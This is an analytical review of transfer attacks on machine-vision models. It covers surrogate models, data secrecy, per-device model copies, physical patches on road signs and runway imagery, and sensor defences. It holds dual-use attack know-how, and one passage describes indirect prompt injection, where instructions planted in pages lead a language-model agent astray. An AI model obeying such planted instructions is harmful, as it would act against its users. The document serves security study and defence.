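Rate limits and query records work only if the attacker queries the target. An attacker can avoid both by preparing the adversarial example on a surrogate model and showing the target only the finished result. Valentin proposes withholding the data used to build the target. This helps only to the extent that an attacker needs that data to build a good surrogate.

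### How a transfer attack works

The attack has four steps:

1. **Data.** The attacker collects and labels inputs like those the target handles, such as photographs of road signs.
2. **Surrogate.** They train a model on this data or download a public one that does a similar job.
3. **Adversarial example.** They have the surrogate's weights, so they can run any white-box attack on it. Many attackers use several surrogates at once and look for a change that fools them all.
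4. **Use.** They present the altered input to the target.

The attack succeeds if a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared several properties of surrogates and found that two correlated with success far more strongly than the rest. One is similarity, meaning that the surrogate's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the target's. The other is smoothness, meaning that the surrogate's gradient changes little when the input changes slightly. Having the target's data should mainly help with similarity. An attacker can make a surrogate smoother by training it differently, without knowing anything about the target.

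### Why models share weaknesses

A change computed for one model can affect another trained separately, even though their weights differ. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace this effect to patterns in the data that both models learn.

They define a feature f as any number that a model could calculate from an input, scaled so that it averages zero over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

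E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A cat's ears are a robust feature, because they stay visible when every pixel changes slightly. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats may predict the label just as well, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to notice. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both kinds of feature.

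To test whether such fragile features are useful, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

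| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a model that relied on what a person can see in those training pictures would have learned the wrong labels and scored below chance on the ordinary pictures. The new model must have learned "cat" from the tiny alterations, so the alterations contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

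The researchers also trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that adversarial examples transfer between models that have learned the same fragile features.

This can't explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and that teach a new model nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that fragile and robust features are entangled, and so less separate than their definitions suggest.

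If the account is broadly right, it weakens the case for keeping a dataset secret. A developer can withhold a set of photographs, but anyone who photographs the same kinds of objects will collect many of the same patterns.

### What withholding the data achieves

The best evidence for Valentin's advice comes from medicine. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested transfer attacks on models that analyse eye photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue. The attacks were considerably less successful when the surrogate and target models were trained on different data, and less successful still when their architectures also differed. The researchers advise developers not to rely only on public datasets and standard pre-trained models, and not to disclose design specifications.

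The benefit of restricting the dataset is hard to predict. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, gave the surrogate and the target equally large training sets and varied how many examples the sets shared, from none to all, and how many classes the two models had in common. Having no shared data could significantly reduce the attack's success, but success didn't rise steadily with the overlap, and the pattern differed between datasets.

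This unpredictability is itself some protection, because an attacker who can't estimate the odds of success may decide not to try. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that judges pain from patients' faces. A patient who wants drugs can't query the model beforehand, doesn't know what categories of pain it uses, and may get only one attempt.

The researchers also reduced the uncertainty with an attack that computes the change many times, each time hiding a random selection of the surrogate's classes, and averages the results. The change then depends less on any class that the target may lack, and the attacker can estimate a minimum success rate in advance.

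An attacker can also manage with much less data than the developer has. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of commercial cloud services, reports that attackers usually have far smaller datasets than the providers. To compensate, they add rotated or otherwise transformed versions of each picture and train the surrogate on adversarial examples so that it learns more robust features.

Li and Guo (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, trained surrogates on only tens of pictures, without access to the target model's data or outputs. The surrogates learned to reconstruct pictures, and the most effective kind learned to reproduce a typical example of each class. Adversarial examples made this way reduced the average accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service to 15.40%. An attack using a ready-made face-recognition model was about as effective.

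Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, describe an attack that alters a picture without using any dataset or model, even a surrogate. It succeeded 98.13% of the time on average against ten well-known ImageNet classifiers.

| Surrogate's data | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the target's | Medical images (Bortsova and colleagues) | Considerably less transfer than with the same data |
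| Overlap from none to all | Several image datasets (Richards and colleagues) | No steady relation between overlap and success |
| Tens of pictures of the same kind | Commercial celebrity recognition (Li and Guo) | Accuracy fell to 15.40% |
| None, and no surrogate | Ten ImageNet classifiers (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) | 98.13% average success |

The results in these rows can't be compared directly, because success depends heavily on how large a change the attacker may make and on whether any wrong answer counts as a success. They still show that withholding data can make an attack harder without making it impossible.

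Restricting the dataset also fails to protect a model if the attacker can collect enough data independently. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) observes that an attacker with as many similar samples as the developer can build a surrogate similar to the developer's model, which makes withholding the original data "meaningless".

A medical dataset should be hard to match. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, note that one public set of 10,015 pictures of skin lesions took 20 years to collect. For the same reason, a developer whose secret dataset leaks can't easily gather another. Leaks are common. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images freely accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers.

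### Public models and public scenes

Secrecy is weakest when the developer started from a public model. The target then shares many of its features with a model that anyone can download, even if the developer later trained it on private data. Bortsova and colleagues found in medical experiments that pre-training both the surrogate and the target on ImageNet could greatly increase transfer, even between different architectures. The increase was largest where pre-training improved accuracy most, so the developers who benefit most from a public model are also the most exposed to these attacks.

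Huang and Chen's attack on phone apps relied on this kind of shared parent model. They made their adversarial examples from internet pictures that were not in the target's training data. The file that names an app's classes can help an attacker find such pictures, because it gives a clue to what data the developer used.

Retraining more of the parent on private data showed no sign of protecting the developer's model when Huang and Chen tested it with a flower classifier. They retrained between 0 and 60 layers of the parent in addition to the final classifier. Their standard attack succeeded 36% of the time when the developer retrained none of these layers and between 50% and 58% when the developer retrained 10 or more. The attacker copied the developer's method each time, so the surrogate changed along with the target. Each test used only 50 pictures, so the increase may be due to chance.

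Attackers can't access the weights or training data of closed vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attacks could still succeed without querying the target model.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) uses public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to compute a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. Across eight classification tasks, the pattern succeeded 69.2% of the time on average when it was computed on ImageNet pictures, and 65.4% when it was computed on another collection, MSCOCO. The choice of public models made more difference than the choice of pictures. These tests were on CLIP models, not closed systems, but they suggest that an attacker with good public models hardly needs the right dataset.

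For some applications, such as those involving road signs or Valentin's runway, the scene is public as well. Road signs follow published designs and stand where everyone can see them. GTSRB, a widely used German traffic-sign dataset, has 39,209 training pictures of 43 signs. A car maker could keep its millions of frames secret, but an attacker who wants to alter one stop sign can download GTSRB or photograph the sign at the junction.

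When the attacker relies on public models, the developer can download the same models, make adversarial examples on them, and train the target to classify those examples correctly. This is easier than making the target resist every possible small change to an input. However, the training covers only the surrogates and attack methods the developer thought of, so an attacker with a privately trained surrogate may still succeed.

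### What secrecy costs, and who can change the data

Withholding the data also keeps it from people who could find faults in the model. An outside tester who can't see the training pictures can't check whether some of them are also in the test set, which would make the reported accuracy too high. Nor can the tester tell whether the data leaves out snow-covered runways or moles on dark skin, except by collecting such pictures and trying them on the model. Other researchers can't repeat the training to see whether the developer was lucky with one run. A developer can reduce these problems by showing the data to a regulator or an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but each additional person with access could leak it.

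Restricting who can read a dataset doesn't stop outsiders from adding to it. Someone who can add training examples can poison the dataset, for instance with pictures of stop signs that have a small yellow square and are labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained model may behave normally except when a stop sign has such a square. A developer who collects pictures from the web or from users gives many people a chance to do this, even if nobody outside the company sees the finished dataset. Preventing it requires different controls, such as recording where each example came from, checking labels and limiting who can change the files.

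### An identical copy as the surrogate

An attacker who buys the same device as the victim doesn't need to build a surrogate model. The model on the attacker's device has the same features, weights and errors as the victim's, so an altered digital picture that fools one will fool the other, even if the training data is kept secret.

Many different products can contain identical copies of a model. Of the 1,345 models that Huang and Chen extracted from Android apps, 1,120 were unmodified copies of Google's standard models for detecting faces, barcodes and text. Of the 394 apps with models, 280 used only these. An attacker could prepare an adversarial example on one app and use it on any other that shares the same model.

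A manufacturer could instead give every device a slightly different model. An attacker could still read and query the model on their own device, but what they learned would apply less well to other people's devices. This is one of the few access-related measures that address the open cell in Valentin's table, where an attacker queries their own unit and then changes the scene in front of the victim's camera.

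### VeilNN: an altered copy for each device

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* with VeilNN, a tool that alters each copy in two ways.

Some of the alterations only disguise the model, to stop an attacker from working back to the original. VeilNN adds groups of neurons whose contributions cancel out, inserts extra layers, and splits or merges existing ones. If the model still computes the same function, its gradient is the same too, so these alterations can't reduce transfer by themselves.

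VeilNN also changes what the model computes. A table of weights W can always be written as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

Here U and V only rotate or reflect a list of numbers, and Σ stretches it by a different amount in each direction (σ₁, σ₂ and so on). VeilNN adds a random amount to each σ, different for each device, so the copies have slightly different decision boundaries.

The researchers measured how often an adversarial example made on one model fooled another:

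| Example made on | Used on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | Altered copies | 80.03% |
| One altered copy | Other altered copies | 45.51% |
| One altered copy | The original model | 41.61% |

VeilNN therefore helps as long as the original model stays secret, which may be hard to ensure. The original could leak from the developer's servers, and a developer who adds VeilNN to an existing app has already sent the original to every user.

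Zhang, Chen and colleagues report an average defence rate of 49.19% over five kinds of attack. By their own definition this is the share of attacks that failed, although their conclusion describes it as a reduction in the attacks' success rate. About half of the attacks still worked, ranging from 42% for the fast gradient sign method to 56% for a method that takes many small gradient steps. The altered models were on average 3.29% less accurate than the original on their normal task.

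The paper's mathematical argument doesn't explain the result very well. It limits the attack's success rate to κ · cos θ, where κ depends on the task and θ is the angle between the directions in which two copies are easiest to fool:

cos θ = Σ sᵢtᵢ / √( Σ sᵢ² · Σ tᵢ² )

In this formula, Σ means a sum, and sᵢ and tᵢ are the altered stretches in the two copies. The argument assumes that each alteration is small compared with the original stretch. But if no stretch changes by more than 10%, the cosine can't fall below (1 − 0.1²) / (1 + 0.1²) = 0.98, so the attacker would be almost unaffected. The measured protection must therefore come from larger alterations or from changes that build up over many layers.

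### Retraining or rewriting each copy

A developer can also make the copies differ by retraining the model for each device from a different random starting point. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared this with VeilNN at ten attack strengths. As the permitted change to the input grew, the share of attacks stopped fell from 56.92% to 35.29% with VeilNN and from 44.29% to 29.83% with retraining. Training the model to resist adversarial examples stopped no attacks when all the copies were identical, because the attacker could design the attacks against the trained model.

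Retraining looked far more effective in an earlier study. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, used three hard-label attacks to find adversarial examples on one copy and then tried them on another. They compared retraining with a cheaper method that they call rewriting, which adds a second set of scores to the model's own:

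copy's scores = M(x) + A(x), scaled to sum to 1

M is the original model, and A is a small function that depends on a secret number unique to each copy. A hardly affects the results on ordinary pictures, but it has many steep bumps and holes that attract an attacker's search. The search tends to end in a hole that only the attacker's own copy has.

The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples that also fooled the other copy.

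| Attack | Pictures | Retrained | Rewritten | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GeoDA | CIFAR-10 | 27.0 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| Boundary Attack | Traffic signs | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| HopSkipJump | Traffic signs | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GeoDA | Traffic signs | 7.8 | 8.4 | 2.3 |

These rates are much lower than VeilNN's, but the two studies used different models, attacks and size limits. Part of the difference may arise because hard-label attacks look for the smallest change that alters the answer. They stop just across the boundary, so a slight shift of the boundary in another copy is enough to restore the right answer. An attacker who expected different copies could push the picture further across.

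Rewriting also works only if the attacker cannot read their own copy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues assume they cannot, and suggest using a TEE or a special-purpose chip to ensure this. An attacker who could read the copy might delete A and attack M, which every device contains.

Retraining takes far more computing and storage than rewriting. Retraining the small CIFAR-10 model took 3,800 seconds per copy on one graphics chip, and each copy needed about 78 megabytes. Making copies for 100,000 devices would take 12 years on one such chip and nearly 8 terabytes of storage. Rewriting needed no training and only 2 kilobytes per copy, and it added 0.4 milliseconds to the usual 3.5 for each answer. It reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on traffic signs.

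With either method, the manufacturer has thousands of models to test instead of one. Each copy makes slightly different mistakes, so testing one doesn't fully cover the rest. For a runway camera, the manufacturer would have to test every copy or persuade the regulator that the differences can't affect safety. An engineer investigating an accident would also need the exact copy from that aircraft.

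Varying the copies could also deter some attackers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that an adversarial example will carry traces of the copy on which the attacker made it, so a manufacturer who records which customer has which copy might be able to identify the source of an attack.

### Combining several copies

An attacker can buy more than one device, and the toy stop-sign classifier shows how this helps them. Suppose the manufacturer has altered the classifier's weights differently on every device, and the victim's copy has weights 4, −2, 3 and −1.2. With the same input and constant as before, the victim's copy gives a score of 0.28. The attacker owns two other copies and may again change each input by 0.03.

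| Attack based on | Weights | Direction for inputs 1 to 4 | Victim's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's first copy | 2, 1, 4, −2.2 | down, down, down, up | 0.09 |
| Attacker's second copy | 3, −4, 4, 0.5 | down, up, down, down | 0.05 |
| Average of the two | 2.5, −1.5, 4, −0.85 | down, up, down, up | −0.03 |

Each of the first two attacks fools the copy it came from but not the victim's copy, because each source copy has one weight with a misleading sign. The third attack succeeds because averaging the copies cancels the random alterations and leaves more of what the copies share.

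Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried a similar attack on real networks. They averaged the copies' outputs and kept only the pictures that fooled every copy the attacker had. The more copies the attacker combined, the more often these pictures fooled the victim's copy.

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) explain this with a simple model. Every copy has the original's weak spots plus some of its own. A picture that fools one copy may be in either kind of spot, but a picture that fools many copies is probably in one of the original's, which the victim's copy shares. With the earlier form of rewriting, the attack's success rate rose in proportion to the number of copies. The researchers expect it to reach 100% eventually.

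They therefore varied A's strength with the gap between the model's two highest scores. A is strong when the gap is very small or very large, and weak in between, so its bumps and holes shift as the attacker alters the picture. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the combined attack then levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies.

That figure may be too optimistic, because the new method also reduced HopSkipJump's success rate on the attacker's own copy, from 97.5% to 44.3%. Zhang, Fang and Chang expect some attacks to loop without reaching the boundary. An attack designed for this defence might do better, as attacks designed for gradient-masking defences did. In a second test, which used a version of the Boundary Attack with up to 10 copies, the success rate was still rising slowly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it would level off.

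Zhang, Chen and colleagues recognise that an attacker might compare several VeilNN copies statistically to reconstruct the original weights. The inserted and rearranged layers are meant to make the weights hard to match up, but an attacker can average the copies' outputs without matching any weights. The paper doesn't measure how well adversarial examples made on several copies work. If the averaged output is close to the original model's, the success rate could rise from 45.51% towards the 80.03% achieved using the original.

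Experiments with models that leak one after another also show that combining copies helps. Shan and colleagues designed Neo, a system for online services whose models attackers steal. After each theft, the provider switches to a new version, trained with some extra synthetic data to shift its decision boundaries. A filter then compares each incoming image's loss on the stolen and new versions. An adversarial example made on the stolen version tends to have an unusually low loss on that version, which lets the filter detect it.

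After one theft, Neo's filter caught at least 99.3% of the adversarial examples. It caught 81% when the attacker combined seven stolen versions of a CIFAR-10 model. Across four tasks, Neo withstood an average of 7 to 11 thefts before more than 20% of attacks succeeded. Other researchers' sets of models, designed to stop attacks from transferring between them, withstood fewer than two.

These figures for Neo allow its filter to reject 5% of benign inputs, so a camera taking 30 pictures a second would lose three frames every two seconds. Checking each picture against seven stolen versions also increased the time per answer from 5 to 35 milliseconds on CIFAR-10. Neo also assumes that the attacker doesn't yet have the current version, but someone who owns a device receives it with the next update.

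## Delivering the input: through the scene or through the sensor

To do harm, an adversarial example prepared on one device must reach the model in another. An attacker can deliver it by changing the scene in front of the victim's sensor, interfering with the sensor from outside, or altering the data after the sensor has recorded it.

| Route | Example | Access to the victim's device | Control over what the model receives |
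|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the scene | A sticker on a road sign | None | Limited, because distance, angle, light and the camera all alter the pattern |
| Interfering with the sensor | A laser aimed at the camera | Usually none, but the attacker has to be close or have a clear line of sight | Limited, because aiming is difficult |
| Altering the data | Software that changes pictures between the camera and the model | The device's software or wiring | Nearly complete |

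An attacker can use light for either of the first two routes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use projectors, lasers and shadows. It also lists one that uses a rapidly flickering light to leave stripes across the picture, which works because many cameras have a rolling shutter that reads out the picture row by row. The review classes all four as attacks that don't use the model's internals, so hiding the weights wouldn't stop them.

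An attacker can also use sound. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers, describes how sound at the right frequency disturbs the motion sensors that steady a camera, which blurs the picture. One team combined this with a printed patch that caused errors only while the sound was playing, so someone who found the patch and tested it without the sound would see nothing wrong.

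A sticker on the lens is a special case, because the attacker has to touch the victim's camera but not its computer, and doesn't have to alter any of the objects in the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) used a pattern of dots that a person looking through the camera would hardly notice.

An attacker who can alter the data has the easiest technical task. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems*, assumed access to the images right after the camera, and ordinary gradient attacks then made their classifier read a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit. But someone with this access hardly needs an adversarial example. They could feed the model a recording of an empty road, and even a perfectly robust model would then be wrong about the actual road ahead. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which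 covers small drones, classes both such synthetic frames and altered pixels as spoofing.

### Making a pattern that survives the journey

The standard way to make a pattern work despite changes in distance, angle and light is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

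E over t∼T of [ log P( y\* | t(x′) ) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

The original object is x, and t is a transformation, such as turning it, moving it away or darkening it. T is the distribution from which the attacker draws transformations, and E is the average over those draws. P is the probability the model gives to y\*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original after both undergo the same transformation, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to this difference.

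An attacker cannot compute the average over every possible view, so at each step they draw a batch of transformations, average the gradients and change the object slightly. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 and simulated camera noise, lighting and the colour errors of a 3D printer.

The toy stop-sign classifier shows why the average matters. Suppose that from a distance the camera blurs input 1 with input 2 and input 3 with input 4, so the model receives the average of each pair.

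| Change to the sign | Score close up | Score from a distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Inputs 1 and 3 down, 2 and 4 up, by 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| All four inputs down by 0.18 | −0.52 | −0.02 |

The best pattern for the close view disappears in the blur because each rise cancels a fall. A pattern that works in both views looks quite different and has to be far stronger. Any change above 0.02 is enough for the close view, but covering both views requires a change above 0.175. Athalye and colleagues found the same tendency in real models, where a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger alteration.

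Researchers printed a turtle designed to make an ImageNet classifier label it a rifle and a baseball designed to make it output "espresso", then photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. It labelled the turtle correctly in only 2% and the baseball in 10%.

The researchers had the classifier's gradients, but an attacker who has only the model's outputs must test each candidate pattern in many views. At 40 views per test, DPAttack's average of 180 queries would become 7,200, which would take 72 seconds at 100 inferences a second. The true number is probably much higher, because a pattern that works in most views is harder to find than one that works in a single picture.

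### From laboratory signs to production cars

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier give the wrong answer the attackers had chosen in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) appeared in reply within months. A classifier only has to name the sign in a picture, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), some researchers concluded that physical attacks weren't a threat at all because they were difficult to carry out.

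Later patches did fool detectors, though only over part of the approach. For *AdROD* (2026), researchers put a patch on a stop sign outdoors and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. They used a published patch that they had chosen because it worked well outside the laboratory. These are its success rates against a standard research detector:

| Distance from the sign | Attack success rate |
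|---|---|
| 20 to 12 metres | No effect |
| 12 to 8 metres | 78% |
| 8 to 4 metres | 100% |
| 4 to 1 metres | 46% |

At long range, the camera couldn't resolve the pattern. At very short range, the patch became less reliable because its designers had included few such close-ups among their transformations. The patch may start working too late to help an attacker, because a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop and has to react to the sign well before then.

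The test of four production cars by Wang, Xie and colleagues, presented at a security conference in 2025, is much closer to a real attack. They tried three published attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, preparing each one on two public detectors. They drove every combination three times, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original papers | Combinations that worked on the cars |
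|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (the 2017 stickers) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best laboratory record failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed production vehicle. Only two attacks worked, both on the stop-sign function of the same car, and neither worked on its speed-limit function. An attack's success rate on research models, high or low, was therefore a poor guide to which products were vulnerable. A manufacturer couldn't rely on the low average success rate, since one car missed the altered stop sign every time.

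Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car from five brands when they tested only one model from each of four. The test cars also travelled at only 5 mph. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph, so the cameras had about six times as many chances to recognise each sign.

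### Why fooling the model may not fool the car

Those extra chances matter because many cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign and its location stored until they had passed the spot.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, succeeding once is enough. If there are n independent moments and the attack works with probability p at each, the chances are

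hiding a sign: pⁿ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the ten moments were independent, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment would hide it at all ten only 35% of the time, while an attack with a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment would create at least one 65% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, so the gap is usually smaller. But when Wang, Xie and colleagues allowed for this memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

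Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the road. All six attacks on the stop-sign function failed against the one car without memory, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The cars' models may have differed too much from the public detectors for the attacks to transfer, which is a common problem. An attacker who had prepared the stickers on the same model of car might have done better, but this experiment didn't test that.

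Other parts of a vehicle's software can also keep an error from affecting how it drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a test in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were running. Zhang, Luo and colleagues discuss a published attack that places objects around a parked car so that a neural network predicts the car will move. They point out that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, may not run a prediction for a stationary object.

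Tracking can also make an attack worse. In a simulation by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, which left the system with too little data to predict where the car was going. An attacker who can't hide an object may therefore only need to change its label briefly.

Some newer driving systems replace many of these separate stages with one model that turns camera images into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on such research planners using recorded drives. On one drive, the collision rate doubled from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners. Those percentages match two and four collisions in twelve, so the sample may have been tiny. Across all the drives, one of the two planners had a collision rate of at most 3.7% with the patches.

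An attacker can also avoid the problem of changing distance by moving with the victim. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle drives ahead of the victim and displays a series of patches chosen to steer it along the attacker's planned route. The attacking vehicle estimates the victim's position from its own and adjusts as it goes. *Beyond Crash* reports high success rates against two driving models, but the tests used a simulator and a small model car.

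### A digital attack on runway pictures

The closest test to Valentin's runway camera is digital. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that finds runways in flight-simulator images. Using the model's weights and gradients, they reduced a standard detector's mAP@50, a score out of 100 that counts a detection only if its box overlaps the real runway well enough, from 95.1 to between 1.6 and 16.0, depending on the attack.

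The alterations were extremely small, limited to a straight-line distance of 1.0 across pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, this changes each colour value by about a seventh of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale, a change that an ordinary image file would round away. An attacker could concentrate the change in fewer pixels, but a camera's own noise would normally swamp anything so faint. The result shows how fragile the detector is to someone who alters the data after the camera, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could paint a working pattern on the tarmac, where the pattern would also have to keep working as the distance fell from kilometres to metres.

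### When the attacker supplies the input

Huang, Zheng and colleagues point out in their July 2026 review that extracting a phone app's model gives an attacker no control over another person's inputs. The attacker would still have to alter that person's input or persuade them to install a modified app. The review calls both approaches impractical and detectable once an app is in use.

This protects people whose apps process only their own material, but many models are built to judge material from someone who wants a wrong answer. A malware author controls every byte of the file and can test versions on their own copy of the scanner until one gets past it. The author can make only changes that keep the malware working, but the file reaches the victim's scanner unaltered. The sender of an explicit picture is in a similar position with SafetyCore, unless the messaging service compresses the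 picture on the way.

Face login falls in between. Someone with a stolen phone controls what is in front of its camera, as did the people who held up masks and photographs to ID.me. The attacker can practise on another phone, but that phone doesn't contain the victim's enrolled face, so the practice is inexact. The stolen phone's limit on failed attempts therefore still protects its owner.

Language-model agents read web pages, emails and documents while carrying out a task, so an attacker can write instructions into a page and wait for an agent to read them. This is the equivalent of altering a road sign, and NIST calls it indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or to the user's account or device, only the ability to write somewhere the agent will read, such as in a product review or a shared document.

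Planted text is easier to deliver intact than a sticker because camera angle and lighting don't change it. But the attacker usually doesn't know what task the agent will be doing or what else it will have read. They can choose wording that works on average over many likely tasks, much as Athalye and colleagues dealt with viewpoints. Altered pictures like those of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy can reach an agent by the same route. A user can't prevent this by guarding their device, since the agent is meant to read other people's material.

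### Protecting the sensor and checking what it reports

A manufacturer can make it much harder to alter data between the camera and the computer. The camera and the computer share a secret key k, and the camera sends a tag with every frame:

tag = MAC( k, frame number, frame )

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output, the tag, nobody can predict without the key. The computer recalculates the tag and rejects the frame if the result differs from the tag it received. The frame number stops an attacker from replaying old frames with their tags. Each vehicle should have its own key, as bank cards do.

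A camera that authenticates its pictures will produce a valid tag for a faithful picture of an adversarial patch, or for a picture taken through a sticker on its lens. Authentication shows where a picture came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether someone tampered with the scene or the lens.

Sensors that send out a signal can do a little more to check whether what they receive is genuine. Some newer laser scanners vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable shape, and radars can vary their frequency, so that an attacker can't easily predict what a genuine echo will look like. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that researchers have already found attacks on the newer scanners. An ordinary camera can't make this kind of check because it only receives light.

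If a system uses several types of sensor, an attacker must deceive more than one or find a case where the system relies on the wrong one. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, researchers had tested only four against a system that combined sensors. The published success rates are therefore weak evidence about vehicles that combine them. Attacks on combined sensors can still succeed. One team built an object that both a camera and a laser scanner missed, and another fooled a combined system by manipulating the laser data alone.

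The second sensor also has to measure what is being checked. A laser scanner can confirm that there is a car ahead, but it is less useful for reading the number on a speed-limit sign. A stored map would be a better check on the sign, although it will be out of date if the real sign has changed.

Checks over time can help because many attacks work only intermittently. A real object doesn't vanish for one frame or jump sideways, so a system can distrust a detection that does. A simple rule can also backfire, since remembering signs defeats an attack that hides a real sign but preserves a false one. Attackers can also adapt to the checks, and one projector attack switches on only in short bursts to avoid anomaly detectors.

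*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to spot a faulty signal. The vision model locates several points on the runway and estimates how uncertain each one is. In principle, all the points should fit a single aircraft position, so a point that fits badly suggests an error and the system can reject the output. This should catch a patch that shifts the model's estimate of one corner of the runway. It would be less likely to catch a pattern that shifted every point consistently, as if the aircraft were a few metres to one side. Such a pattern is harder to make, but an attacker with their own unit could test whether each attempt passed the check.

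### Does hardware access make certification impossible?

Valentin claims that hardware access makes certification "near impossible". This is true of a certificate that promises safety whatever the attacker does, but the problem has little to do with neural networks. For example, someone alone with an aircraft can cut a control cable. Aviation authorities still certify the design, and rely on separate rules about who may approach the aircraft and who must inspect it.

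A certificate can also cover attackers who have the hardware, provided it states how capable those attackers are. Evaluators of smart-card chips assume that a thief will have the card on a workbench. They rate attacks by the time, skill and equipment involved, and certify that the chip resists attacks up to a given level. A vehicle maker could seek similar certification for the camera's key, the authenticated link and the software that starts the computer. The lens would be harder to include because it has to face the outside world, where an attacker can place a sticker for almost no money.

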